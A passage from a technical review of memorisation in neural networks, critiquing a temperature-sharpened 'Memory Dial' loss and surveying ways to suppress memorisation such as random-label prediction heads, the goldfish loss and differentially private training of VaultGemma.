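| Unseen accuracy, ARC | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| Unseen accuracy, PIQA | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| Unseen accuracy, COPA | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Unseen accuracy, BoolQ | 64.2% | 63.9% |
| Unseen accuracy, OpenBookQA | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Similarity between repeated answers to a prompt | 0.372 | 0.528 |

Unseen accuracy fell in 22 of the 30 comparisons across all six models, but never by more than 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error of a 950-question test. In smaller tests in Turkish and Chinese, and with *τ* between 0.05 and 0.5, seen accuracy also rose and unseen accuracy changed little.

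Unchanged accuracy on unseen questions is weaker evidence of separation than it may appear, because fifty questions are unlikely to teach a model school science under any loss. Even if the model stored the answers in weights it also uses to reason about science, a short run might not change those weights enough to affect its accuracy on other questions. The *Hubble* experiments inserted benchmark questions at random under ordinary training, and they too mostly improved performance only on the inserted questions.

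Zhang and Emami caution that *α* adds to whatever memorisation pressure ordinary training already produces, so *α* = 0 does not mean that there is no memorisation. They also say they do not claim to isolate memorisation cleanly from other abilities, with which it remains intertwined in neural networks. They are less cautious in the published abstract, where they write that *α* "reliably controls memorization".

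### Which predictions the sharpened loss changes

Zhang and Emami explain the effect as a "rich-get-richer" process, in which sharpening reinforces the tokens that a model already favours. The gradient formula allows a direct check. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and call the difference between the correct token's logit and the other's its lead. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the correct token's logit upwards:

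| Lead of the correct token | Its ordinary probability | Push, standard loss | Push, sharpened loss | Push, mixture at *α* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.731 | 10.0 | 6.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 5.0 | 3.20 |
| +0.5 | 62% | 0.378 | 0.067 | 0.191 |
| +1 | 73% | 0.269 | 0.0005 | 0.108 |

The sharpened loss does nearly the opposite of what the explanation suggests. It pushes hard when the model's prediction is wrong or barely right, and almost stops once the correct token has a modest lead. The two losses push equally hard when the correct token has an ordinary probability of about 58%. Above that, raising *α* weakens the push. At a lead of +1, the mixture with *α* = 0.6 pushes 40% as hard as ordinary training. The figures would differ for a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but a correct token with a large enough lead over all other tokens would still get almost no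 push.

When a prediction is wrong, the sharpened loss is roughly ten times the difference between the highest logit and the correct token's logit. Minimising it therefore mainly corrects cases where the wrong token ranks first. This could well raise accuracy on repeated questions, since a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer ranks first. It could also help a model store a surprising string, such as a phone number, because its early predictions of the digits would mostly be wrong. But a model also predicts many tokens in ordinary text wrongly, and the loss corrects those just as strongly.

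The sharpened loss also favours predictions that are underconfident at the ordinary temperature when the next token is uncertain. Suppose one token follows a phrase 90% of the time and another follows it 10% of the time. The ordinary loss is lowest when the common token has a logit lead of about 2.2, which gives it a probability of 90%. At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of 0.22 gives the same probability, so the sharpened loss is lowest there. But at the ordinary temperature, a lead of 0.22 gives the common token a probability of about 55%, and the average loss on such tokens rises from 0.33 to 0.61.

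A model trained to completion at *α* = 1 should therefore be too unsure of its predictions at the ordinary temperature, and its loss on unseen text should rise. But Zhang and Emami report that the loss on unseen questions stayed almost the same (2.58 and 2.56). The runs may have been too short for the effect to develop, in which case longer training at *α* = 1 could harm general prediction.

### More memorisation or faster learning

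Ordinary training directly minimises the standard loss on the seen questions, yet the model trained that way ended with the highest standard loss on them, which suggests that it had not finished learning them. In a follow-up test on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, GPT-2 Small at *α* = 0 scored 63.5% on seen questions and 63.2% on unseen ones, so it had gained almost nothing from repeated training on the answers. If the model had not finished learning, a change that only made it learn faster would look like a change in how much it memorises.

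Lowering the training temperature can have this effect. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) showed that early in training with gradient descent, a temperature of *τ* acts like multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by 1/*τ*². One factor of 1/*τ* comes from the larger gradients, and the other comes from dividing the logits by *τ*, which makes any change in them 1/*τ* times as large. For *τ* = 0.1, the effective learning rate is 100 times as high.

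The increase was probably smaller in Memory Dial. Zhang and Emami used AdamW, a training method that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This should cancel most of the first factor and leave an effective increase of about ten times at *α* = 1. They also kept the learning rate at 0.00005 for every *α*, whereas Agarwala and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the best learning rate was roughly proportional to the temperature. The models may therefore not have been equally well tuned.

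The timing of the effect is also consistent with a learning-rate explanation. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 200 of the 449 steps, and the losses on seen and unseen questions began to diverge at around step 200. The gap could have opened then because the updates had reached their full size. But when Zhang and Emami trained GPT-2 Small on ARC for 2,000 steps, accuracy on seen questions was still higher with larger *α*. This counts against the idea that *α* only brings forward what ordinary training would soon have reached. It doesn't rule out a learning-rate effect, because the *α* = 0 model was still trained with only one learning-rate setting.

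A run at *α* = 0 would test this if the learning rate were raised, or the seen questions repeated more often, until the loss on them fell to the 1.74 that GPT-2 Small reached at *α* = 1. If the loss on unseen questions also stays near 2.56, the sharpened loss has no special ability to raise memorisation alone. If the loss on unseen questions rises, the sharpened loss has an effect that ordinary training with a higher rate or more repetition does not.

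### Figures that conflict

To show that *α* does more than change the temperature, Zhang and Emami trained GPT-2 Small with a single temperature in place of the mixture. But a single temperature of 0.1 is exactly the same objective as *α* = 1 with *τ* = 0.1. The single-temperature model answered 67.4% of the seen ARC-Easy questions correctly, while the mixture at *α* = 0.6 reached 73.2%. The same drop appears at every temperature they tried:

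| *τ* | Seen accuracy, *α* = 0 | Seen accuracy, *α* = 0.6 | Seen accuracy, single temperature (the same as *α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63.4% | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 72.1% | 66.8% |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 70.3% | 65.1% |

If these figures are right, either seen accuracy peaks at an intermediate value of *α*, which contradicts the main finding that it keeps rising up to *α* = 1, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. A mixture might work better than either of its parts, but then a higher *α* would not always mean more memorisation.

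Accuracy on unseen questions also differs between the main experiment and the follow-up tests. At *α* = 0, GPT-2 Small scored 45.8% on ARC in the main experiment and 63.2% on ARC-Easy in a follow-up test. The easier questions may explain some of that gap, but they cannot explain the gap on PIQA, where GPT-2 Small trained with only the sharpened loss scored 62.8% in the main experiment and 67.9% in the single-temperature test. On OpenBookQA, a follow-up test gave 58.7% at *α* = 0, while even the largest model reached only 48.6% in the main experiment. These differences are several times larger than the changes in unseen accuracy used to support the claim that generalisation is stable.

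Another problem with that OpenBookQA test is that Zhang and Emami report "seen" accuracy rising from 59.1% to 67.0%, although they inserted no benchmark questions. They inserted none because they wanted to show that the effect does not depend on doing so. If the training data contained none of the "seen" questions, the improvement on them would be generalisation. If the model had encountered them in some other way, the division into seen and unseen questions needs an explanation.

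Some of the seen accuracies are also impossible under the described design. A score on 50 questions can change only in steps of 2 points, and an average over three runs only in steps of two-thirds of a point. The average could therefore be 63.3% or 64.0%, but not 63.5% or 73.2%. The follow-up tests must have used a different number of questions or runs, or another scoring method. Zhang and Emami state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a form that accompanies the paper, that all results give the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. However, the results of several follow-up tests, including the single-temperature one, have no standard deviations.

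#### A gap that shrinks and a gap that grows

Zhang and Emami present the perplexity gap, which is the perplexity on unseen examples minus that on seen ones, as independent confirmation that *α* controls memorisation. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a model that predicts a text well has a low perplexity on it. On SWAG, a benchmark about what happens next in a described scene, the gap fell from 5.70 at *α* = 0 to 0.58 at *α* = 1. They interpret the smaller gap as stronger memorisation.

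But memorisation lowers perplexity more on seen examples than on unseen ones, which widens the gap. In the losses reported for GPT-2 Small, the difference between unseen and seen loss grows from 0.17 to 0.82, and the perplexity gap grows from about 2.1 to 7.2. The SWAG result comes from different data, so both sets of measurements could be correct, but they cannot both be evidence of more memorisation. A smaller gap on SWAG would more naturally mean that the model treated seen and unseen examples more alike.

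#### Model sizes

Zhang and Emami also conclude that larger models respond more strongly to memorisation pressure. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the slope is 0.097 for DistilGPT2 and 0.206 for OPT-27B. Three of their models are called OPT-250M, OPT-13B and OPT-27B, and they say they started the two largest from publicly released checkpoints. However, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists models with 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B and 175B weights, and none with 250M or 27B.

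The largest reported size, 27 billion weights, may be missing a decimal point, and perhaps OPT-13B is too. Standard training with AdamW takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 27 billion weights would need about 430 gigabytes. Zhang and Emami used at most two processors with 80 gigabytes each, which would easily fit a model with 2.7 billion weights. This isn't conclusive, because they could have used a method that saves memory. If both names are missing a decimal point, the order of the models by size stays the same, but the largest is a tenth as large as reported.

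The trend is plausible. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorisation grows with model size and with the number of copies of a text, but that the picture is more complicated across model families. The six models here come from several families. The original training data of the two largest may also have included the benchmark questions. That exposure is the same at every *α*, so it does not undermine comparisons within one model, but it could affect how much the model responds to *α*. Comparing several sizes from one family, with the same earlier training data, would give better evidence.

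No independent replication, published reply or public code seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Rerunning GPT-2 Small at *α* = 0, 0.6 and 1 with a single scoring method would settle most of these conflicts with little compute. Zhang and Emami say one run takes one to two hours on a single processor.

### Text that appears only once

Most training text is not repeated many times, as the 50 questions were, so Zhang and Emami also looked at sequences that appear exactly once in the training data. GPT-2 Small's suffix loss on these sequences fell from 3.42 at *α* = 0 to 3.18 at *α* = 0.3 and 2.94 at *α* = 0.6. They take this as evidence that the model had memorised the sequences more strongly.

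They did not run the same test on comparable unseen sequences, so the drop may include a general improvement in prediction. If the loss on unseen sequences from the same sources had fallen from 3.45 to 3.00, then 0.45 of the 0.48 improvement on seen text would be general and only 0.03 specific to the training data. If that loss had stayed at 3.45, nearly all the improvement would be memorisation. The flat loss on unseen benchmark questions slightly favours the second possibility, but those questions are a different kind of text.

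Cooper and colleagues propose a test for a single passage, based on its rank among comparable unseen passages:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unseen passages + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the seen one, the *p*-value is 0.005. To use this test with Memory Dial, an experimenter would need to score the unseen passages again at each value of *α*. A change that improved all predictions equally would then not affect the ranks or the measured memorisation.

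A test of memorisation also has to draw its seen sequences from those the model actually trained on. At eight per batch, a run of 449 steps covers at most 3,592 ordinary sequences, so a sequence that appears once in the pool of 10 to 20 billion tokens probably never appears in a given run.

The finding that models memorise frequent sequences more easily has a similar weakness. Zhang and Emami sorted sequences into three groups by how common their individual tokens are, not by how often the whole sequence appears. They then measured the total loss on 16-token suffixes:

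| Group | Loss at *α* = 0 | Loss at *α* = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokens | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle group | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare tokens | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

The low loss on the first group may only reflect how predictable common words are. The middle group has the lowest loss at both settings, so loss does not simply rise or fall with frequency. If the reduction in loss is the better measure, the sequences of rare tokens responded most to the added pressure. The choice of measure can reverse the order, as in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues with artificial languages.

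### Other changes in the models

For *α* to control memorisation alone, behaviour that doesn't depend on particular training examples should stay the same. Accuracy on unseen questions is only a partial check of this. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from initial logits of different sizes, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. Even when accuracy on the original task was similar, the networks differed in their internal representations and in how well these worked for other kinds of image. For example, when a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on a different dataset, the final layer's shortfall relative to the best layer grew from 16% to 51%. The study looked at higher temperatures and Memory Dial uses lower ones, so the direction of the effect may not carry over. But it shows that changing the training temperature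 can affect a network in ways that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure.

Zhang and Emami did find changes outside recall. They had GPT-2 Small continue each of eight prompts ten times, and measured the similarity of two continuations as the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. Average similarity rose from 0.372 at *α* = 0 to 0.528 at *α* = 1. The prompts included everyday ones with no particular passage to recall, such as "If you drop a glass on a concrete floor, it will". The model may simply have come to assign more probability to its most likely next tokens on all kinds of text.

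Fitting a small dataset can also greatly alter a model's general behaviour. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on 2,000 sequences until the training loss was close to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity on unseen text rose from 13.1 to 103, which would normally indicate severe overfitting. Yet people judged its greedy-decoded continuations of new texts at least as good as the originals 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6% before fine-tuning. The continuations also became much less repetitive. Fewer than 2% of them shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the fine-tuning data, so copying cannot explain the improvement.

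This procedure, called hyperfitting, made individual texts more varied, while Memory Dial made repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. These results are compatible because hyperfitted models put most of their probability on one token at each step, so repeated samples from the same prompt would probably also be similar. In both cases, training meant to fit particular examples changed how the model wrote in response to unrelated prompts.

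In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether greater confidence alone could explain the effect of hyperfitting. They lowered the temperature of the original TinyLlama model to about 0.59, which made its predictions as concentrated as those of the hyperfitted version. The share of distinct tokens in its text stayed at about 0.40, compared with 0.68 after hyperfitting. Lowering the temperature does not change which token ranks first, but hyperfitting did at 43% of steps, so it changed the model's token rankings as well as its confidence.

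The same control would be more informative for Memory Dial, because Zhang and Emami sampled tokens at random. They could lower the sampling temperature of the *α* = 0 model until its predictions were as concentrated as those at *α* = 1. If the similarity of its answers also rose to about 0.53, greater confidence could by itself explain the loss of diversity. If the similarity stayed lower, the sharpened loss must also have changed which answers the model preferred.

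Outside the five benchmarks, truthfulness changed the most. GPT-2 Small's score on TruthfulQA rose from 32.4% at *α* = 0 to 41.7% at *α* = 0.6, while the overlap between its wording and the reference answers hardly changed. Zhang and Emami attribute the gain mainly to stronger recall of facts in the training data. That is possible, but TruthfulQA is an awkward test of this idea. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the benchmark targets "imitative" falsehoods, which models pick up from things people commonly say. Stronger recall of common text could just as well make a model repeat more of these falsehoods.

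A model can also score as truthful without saying much. *TruthfulQA* (2021) counts truthful answers separately from those that are both truthful and informative. For 73.8% of the questions, at least one of the largest models from four families gave a truthful answer, but for only 44.6% did at least one give an answer that was also informative. A rise in truthfulness alone could therefore come from vaguer answers. Zhang and Emami used no human judges, so scoring informativeness and reading the answers would help to settle what changed. If the model became better at answering questions absent from its training data, *α* improved generalisation too.

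## Suppressing memorisation during training

Memory Dial raised memorisation and tested whether accuracy on unseen examples changed. An experimenter can also change training so that a network memorises less. The result is informative about generalisation only if the change reduces memorisation throughout the network without affecting other learning. Most available methods fail to meet one of these conditions.

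### Wrong labels that are already known

Memorisation is easiest to suppress when the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. In *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026) trained image classifiers on data that included deliberately wrong labels, and set the loss on those examples to zero from the start. Ordinary training fitted about 99.9% of the wrong labels. With the loss set to zero, the networks reproduced the wrong labels for only about 0.4% of those images, and test accuracy reached about 91% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

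Masking also worked when it began late in training. A network that had memorised nearly all the wrong labels continued training on correctly labelled images alone. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 99.9% to 11%, and its test accuracy rose from 63.0% to 91.9%.

A network that gets no training signal from a label cannot memorise it, so the mask is almost guaranteed to work. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, accuracy was 92% when Zhang, Liu and Wang knew which labels were wrong, and 85 to 87% when they had to estimate it. They ran several settings, including SVHN with 30% or 60% wrong labels, with only one random seed. One mechanism they had inferred from a single seed disappeared when they ran two more, but the gap between masked and ordinary training is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

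### The random-label prediction head

With ordinary data there is nothing to mask, because a network learns shared patterns and individual details from the same correctly labelled photograph. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues address this by giving every training image a second label, drawn at random and fixed throughout training. A small extra output layer, the random-label prediction head, learns to predict this label from the output of the feature extractor, which is the network without its final classification layer. The head can predict these labels reliably only if the features distinguish individual training images.

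If *p* is the probability that the head gives to an image's random label, the two losses are

head loss = −log *p*

penalty = −log(1 − *p*)

The head loss changes only the head, so an experimenter can measure memorisation without affecting the network. The penalty, multiplied by a weight *λ*, changes only the feature extractor, pushing it towards features from which the head cannot recover the label. The penalty is 0.01 when *p* is 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. Becker and colleagues print it without the minus sign, but that would reward the network for making its images recognisable, which contradicts their description.

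Useful values of *λ* are large, around 10,000 on ImageNet. The head there classifies images into 100,000 random labels, so *p* is about 0.00001 when its predictions are at chance. The penalty's gradient with respect to the label's logit equals *p*, so without a large *λ* the penalty would barely change the feature extractor.

The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity from the older theory of generalisation. For *m* examples with random labels *σ*ᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

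*R* = E[max over models *h* of (1/*m*) Σ *σ*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)]

where E is the average over random labellings. *R* is 1 for a family of models that can fit every labelling and 0 for a single fixed classifier. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model in the family satisfies

true error ≤ training error + *R* + 3√(log(2/*δ*) ÷ 2*m*)

For the same training error, a lower *R* therefore gives a better guarantee on unseen data. The head's accuracy is only a stand-in for *R*, because the rest of the network trains on true labels. But the two seem related, since across networks of different widths, the head's accuracy correlated strongly with how well the whole network could fit random labels.

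#### Effects on accuracy

Becker and colleagues first trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. Without the penalty, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels. A head attached to an untrained network failed, so the feature extractor must have learned the necessary information during training. A strong enough penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance. At the best setting, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell.

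The benefit depended on the data:

| Training data | Effect of the penalty on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | Up by 1.5 points |
| ImageNet with added wrong labels | A larger gain |
| Small subsets of ImageNet | No gain |
| CIFAR-100 | A loss, even with a weak penalty |
| Long-tailed ImageNet, with few images in some classes | Classes with fewer than 80 training images no longer learned |
| Yahoo! Answers (text) | No gain |

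Two different architectures lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the data caused the drop. The pattern broadly fits the long-tail explanation. When a class has many images, the features they share are likely to reflect the class itself, whereas features shared by only a few images may be coincidences. The loss of rare classes is weaker evidence than it looks, because that experiment used a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for ordinary ImageNet. A penalty that strong may have interfered with learning from small classes in general.

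#### What the head detects

The head's accuracy measures how recognisable the training images are to the network, which is not quite the same as memorisation. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on individual images had a correlation of only 0.08 with the scores that Feldman and Zhang obtained by training with and without each image. Becker and colleagues argue that those scores measure generalisation, since two near-identical images can both get a low score even if the network has memorised them. That is a fair point about duplicates, but the head's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of memorisation, because a network could tell two images apart even if its classification of each didn't depend on having trained on that image.

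Wrong labels provide a more direct test. When 10% of the ImageNet labels were wrong, the penalty reduced how many of them the network fitted, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. The penalty therefore reduces memorisation of labels, but it did much less to hide which images the network had trained on. An attack that used the network's logits to predict whether an image was in the training set was right 64.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.3% with it, compared with 50% for random guessing.

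Reducing the head's accuracy to chance also doesn't mean that the information has gone. Becker and colleagues froze a feature extractor trained with the penalty and trained a new head on it, using the same random labels. The new head recovered 14.65% of them. This is well below 70%, but chance is 0.001%. (They give the penalty weight in this test as 10⁻⁴, presumably a slip for 10⁴.)

#### Memorisation that moved elsewhere

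The most important result for anyone designing such an experiment is that penalising only the last of the transformer's 12 layers moved memorisation to earlier layers. Separate heads attached to each layer showed that random-label accuracy fell in layers 10 to 12 but rose in layers 2 to 6. An experimenter who measured only the penalised layer would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had removed memorisation.

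Becker and colleagues suggest that the network converted details of individual images into class information in earlier layers. If layer 5 recognises a particular training photograph and passes on only "beagle", the last layer contains nothing that identifies the photograph, although the answer still depends on having memorised it. In support of this, classifiers attached to the earlier layers became more accurate under the penalty.

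The next experiment penalised all 12 layers at once. Random-label accuracy fell in every layer, even with moderate penalty weights, but test accuracy did not improve. Heads placed inside the layers still detected some memorisation in the last four layers. Penalising every layer may also have been too harsh, since early layers may need detailed features for purposes other than memorisation.

When the penalty was applied only to layer 8, random-label accuracy dropped almost to zero there and recovered in later layers, yet test accuracy improved about as much as when the penalty was on the last layer. Later layers receive their information from layer 8, so the details must have passed through it in a form the head could not decode. Test accuracy therefore rose when the penalty only hid or moved memorisation, but not when it suppressed memorisation in every layer. This makes it hard to attribute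 the 1.5-point gain to less memorisation overall. The penalty may instead have helped by changing where in the network the class information forms.

The text model behaved differently. Penalising its last layer reduced random-label accuracy in all the layers, so the shift is not inevitable.

#### Reshuffled labels as a placebo

The penalty could also have raised accuracy through a side effect, such as changing the size of the features. To check this, Becker and colleagues ran a placebo control in which they reshuffled the random labels at every pass through the data. This kept the extra head and the penalty but left no fixed labels to learn. Test accuracy did not improve, and it fell when the penalty was strong. The gain on ImageNet therefore depends on keeping the labels fixed.

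The placebo is an imperfect control. Its head can't learn the reshuffled labels and assigns them probabilities close to chance, so the penalty's gradients stay small, whereas fixed labels produce larger gradients whenever the head begins to learn them. A closer control would scale up the reshuffled penalty until its gradients were as large as those in the real runs.

### Memorisation that hides a bad rule

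Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A network can classify nearly all of them by background and memorise the few cows on sand. Its training loss then reaches zero, so it has no remaining error from which to learn what a cow looks like. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that this can happen in a simple linear classifier when each example has a feature for the animal, a stronger one for the background and, in one version, many random features of its own.

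Without the random features, the classifier ends up relying on the animal. With them, it still fits every training example, but on unseen examples it follows the background, so its accuracy is 50% if the backgrounds are balanced. The two versions differ only in the opportunity to memorise, so in this simplified setting memorisation clearly prevents the classifier from learning the right rule.

Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, begins with two helper networks, each trained on half the data. Each helper predicts the classes of the half it has not seen. After some calibration, the logarithms of these held-out probabilities, *q*, go into the main classifier's loss:

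loss = −log softmax(logits + log *q*), taken at the correct class

For a cow on sand, *q* might be 0.1 for cow and 0.9 for camel. If the main classifier has no preference, its loss on this image is 2.3. For a cow on grass, with the probabilities reversed, the loss is 0.1. The helpers already predict what they can from the background, so the main classifier can reduce its loss most by learning features that explain the exceptions. The adjustment applies only during training.

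Bayat and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which some groups break the usual pattern, such as waterbirds photographed on land. In these runs they used group labels only to choose the final model:

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, memorisation-aware | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, memorisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
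| CelebA (faces) | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose in every case, while average accuracy fell in three of the four. On Waterbirds, estimated memorisation scores also fell, especially for the unusual groups. But this does not establish that less memorisation caused the improvement. The improvement could instead have lowered the scores, because a network that learns a better rule predicts an example better without having trained on it, and the example's memorisation score then falls automatically.

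Bayat and colleagues do not treat all memorisation as harmful. In a small regression task with noisy targets, a model with weak example-specific features used them to fit the noise and still learned the true curve. When those features were stronger, the model learned the curve only partly, and without them it distorted its learned curve to fit the noise. Suppressing memorisation could therefore help or hurt, depending on how the model would otherwise fit the noise.

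### The goldfish loss

For language models, a common aim is to prevent word-for-word reproduction. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, do this by leaving some tokens out of the loss:

goldfish loss = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *G*ᵢ log P(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here *G*ᵢ is 0 for skipped tokens and 1 for the rest, and |*G*| is the number of tokens kept. On average, the method skips one token in *k*. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them. When it generates the passage, it therefore has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original text.

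Small changes in probability compound over a long passage. If a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999, it reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token and gives the correct one a probability of 0.95, the figure drops to about 1%.

Training must skip the same tokens every time the passage appears, because otherwise the model would eventually train on every token. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip a token by applying a fixed function, called a hash, to the 13 tokens before it.

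After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a model with 7 billion weights could reproduce 84 of them exactly when trained with the ordinary loss, but none when the loss skipped one token in four. Token skipping was also tested in a more realistic run, with 2,000 passages repeated 50 times among 20 billion tokens. The overlap between generated and original text was then close to that of a model that had never seen the passages, and benchmark scores hardly changed. Because a quarter of its tokens gave no training signal, the model learned more slowly, needing 26.7 billion tokens to match the validation loss that ordinary training reached with 20 billion.

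In other tests, the model still showed a good deal of memorisation. In the experiment with 100 articles, the sequences its output shared with the originals were about twice as long as those for a model that had not trained on them. An attack that combined the model's loss with how well a text compresses identified over 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the unseen ones. The goldfish loss thus separates exact recitation from general ability in the model's behaviour, but leaves much of the underlying memorisation in place.

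The goldfish loss has since worked in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models of up to 8 billion weights on passages that had appeared up to 128 times in training. It used Rouge-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the model's output and the original, as a fraction of the original's length. With ordinary training, the largest model scored above 0.95 on most passages that had appeared 128 times. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, although the loss skipped only 2% of tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained with the goldfish loss on 15 trillion tokens. They scored about 0.18 on passages that had appeared 128 times in training, the same as on unseen passages.

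The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 test passages, which scored at least 0.7 and all came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works appear on the web in slightly different versions. A different line break changes the hash, so the gaps fall in different places and together the versions cover the whole text.

The method is also weak at protecting short secrets. If a phone number takes five tokens and the method skips 2% of tokens at random, there is about a 90% chance that it skips none of the five. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on essays and medical cases containing personal details. They tested the usual regularisers and modified losses, including the goldfish loss, and found that almost none of them reduced memorisation of those details much.

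Their own method turns their two-model score into a penalty on each token, with one model as a fixed reference for the main one:

penalty = *w* × max(0, log-probability from main model − log-probability from reference − threshold)

With *w* = 1, the penalty cancels the ordinary training signal on any token that the main model predicts better than the reference by more than the threshold. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little increase in held-out loss. The advantage also appeared under scores that the method did not train against. The defence is empirical, and attackers who adapt to it might do better.

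### Differentially private training

Differential privacy provides a proof where the other methods rely on tests. A training procedure has this property, with parameters *ε* and *δ*, if for any two datasets that differ in one unit and any set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^*ε* × P(outcome without it) + *δ*

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The developer chooses the unit, which could be a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give more protection. The standard training method shrinks each unit's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise large enough to mask the influence that remains.

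The definition compares training with and without an example, as counterfactual memorisation does. With *ε* = 2, and ignoring the tiny *δ*, including the example can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without a particular phone number would produce it once in a billion attempts, training on it once could raise that to at most about 7 in a billion. The same limit allows a much larger absolute increase for likelier outcomes. A 12% probability could rise to almost 90%, so even a strong guarantee doesn't rule out high label memorisation.

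In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a Google language model with differential privacy from the start. It had 1 billion weights and was then the largest such model with public weights. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with *ε* at most 2.0 and *δ* at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, which reduced the relative effect of the added noise. To test for memorisation, they prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

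The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of unit. A long document spans several sequences, and the training mixture could contain the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit. By a standard rule, the guarantee for all seven copies has an *ε* of 14, which allows an outcome to become about 1.2 million times as likely. This provides almost no assurance for such a text, although the extraction test found no sign of a problem.

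The cost in performance was large:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, examined the effect on facts more closely by having models write encyclopaedia articles and measuring the share of claims that the real article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predate the articles. A Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, but it has twice as many weights, so neither the Gemma 2 nor the Gemma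 3 comparison isolates the effect of privacy.

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison, because the starting model is the same. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on articles written after its training data were collected. Its score on AI topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy. With differential privacy, it rose only to 33.8% at *ε* = 16 and fell to 31.6% at *ε* = 8. Private fine-tuning thus hindered the learning of new facts, but it did not significantly affect knowledge from the original training.

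They also trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeating each fact a set number of times in each of 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With *ε* = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with *ε* at or below 13 the model learned none of them. These thresholds come from a tiny dataset and would not apply to VaultGemma, whose very large batches make the noise less damaging.

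The long-tail explanation predicts the loss of facts that appear only once, because such facts are hard to learn without memorisation. But VaultGemma also scored about 20 points lower than Gemma 3 on school science and common sense, which depend less on isolated facts. Clipping and noise weaken every example's contribution, including to shared patterns, so the lower scores can't be used to estimate how much generalisation depends on memorisation.

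## Giving memorised content its own parts of the network

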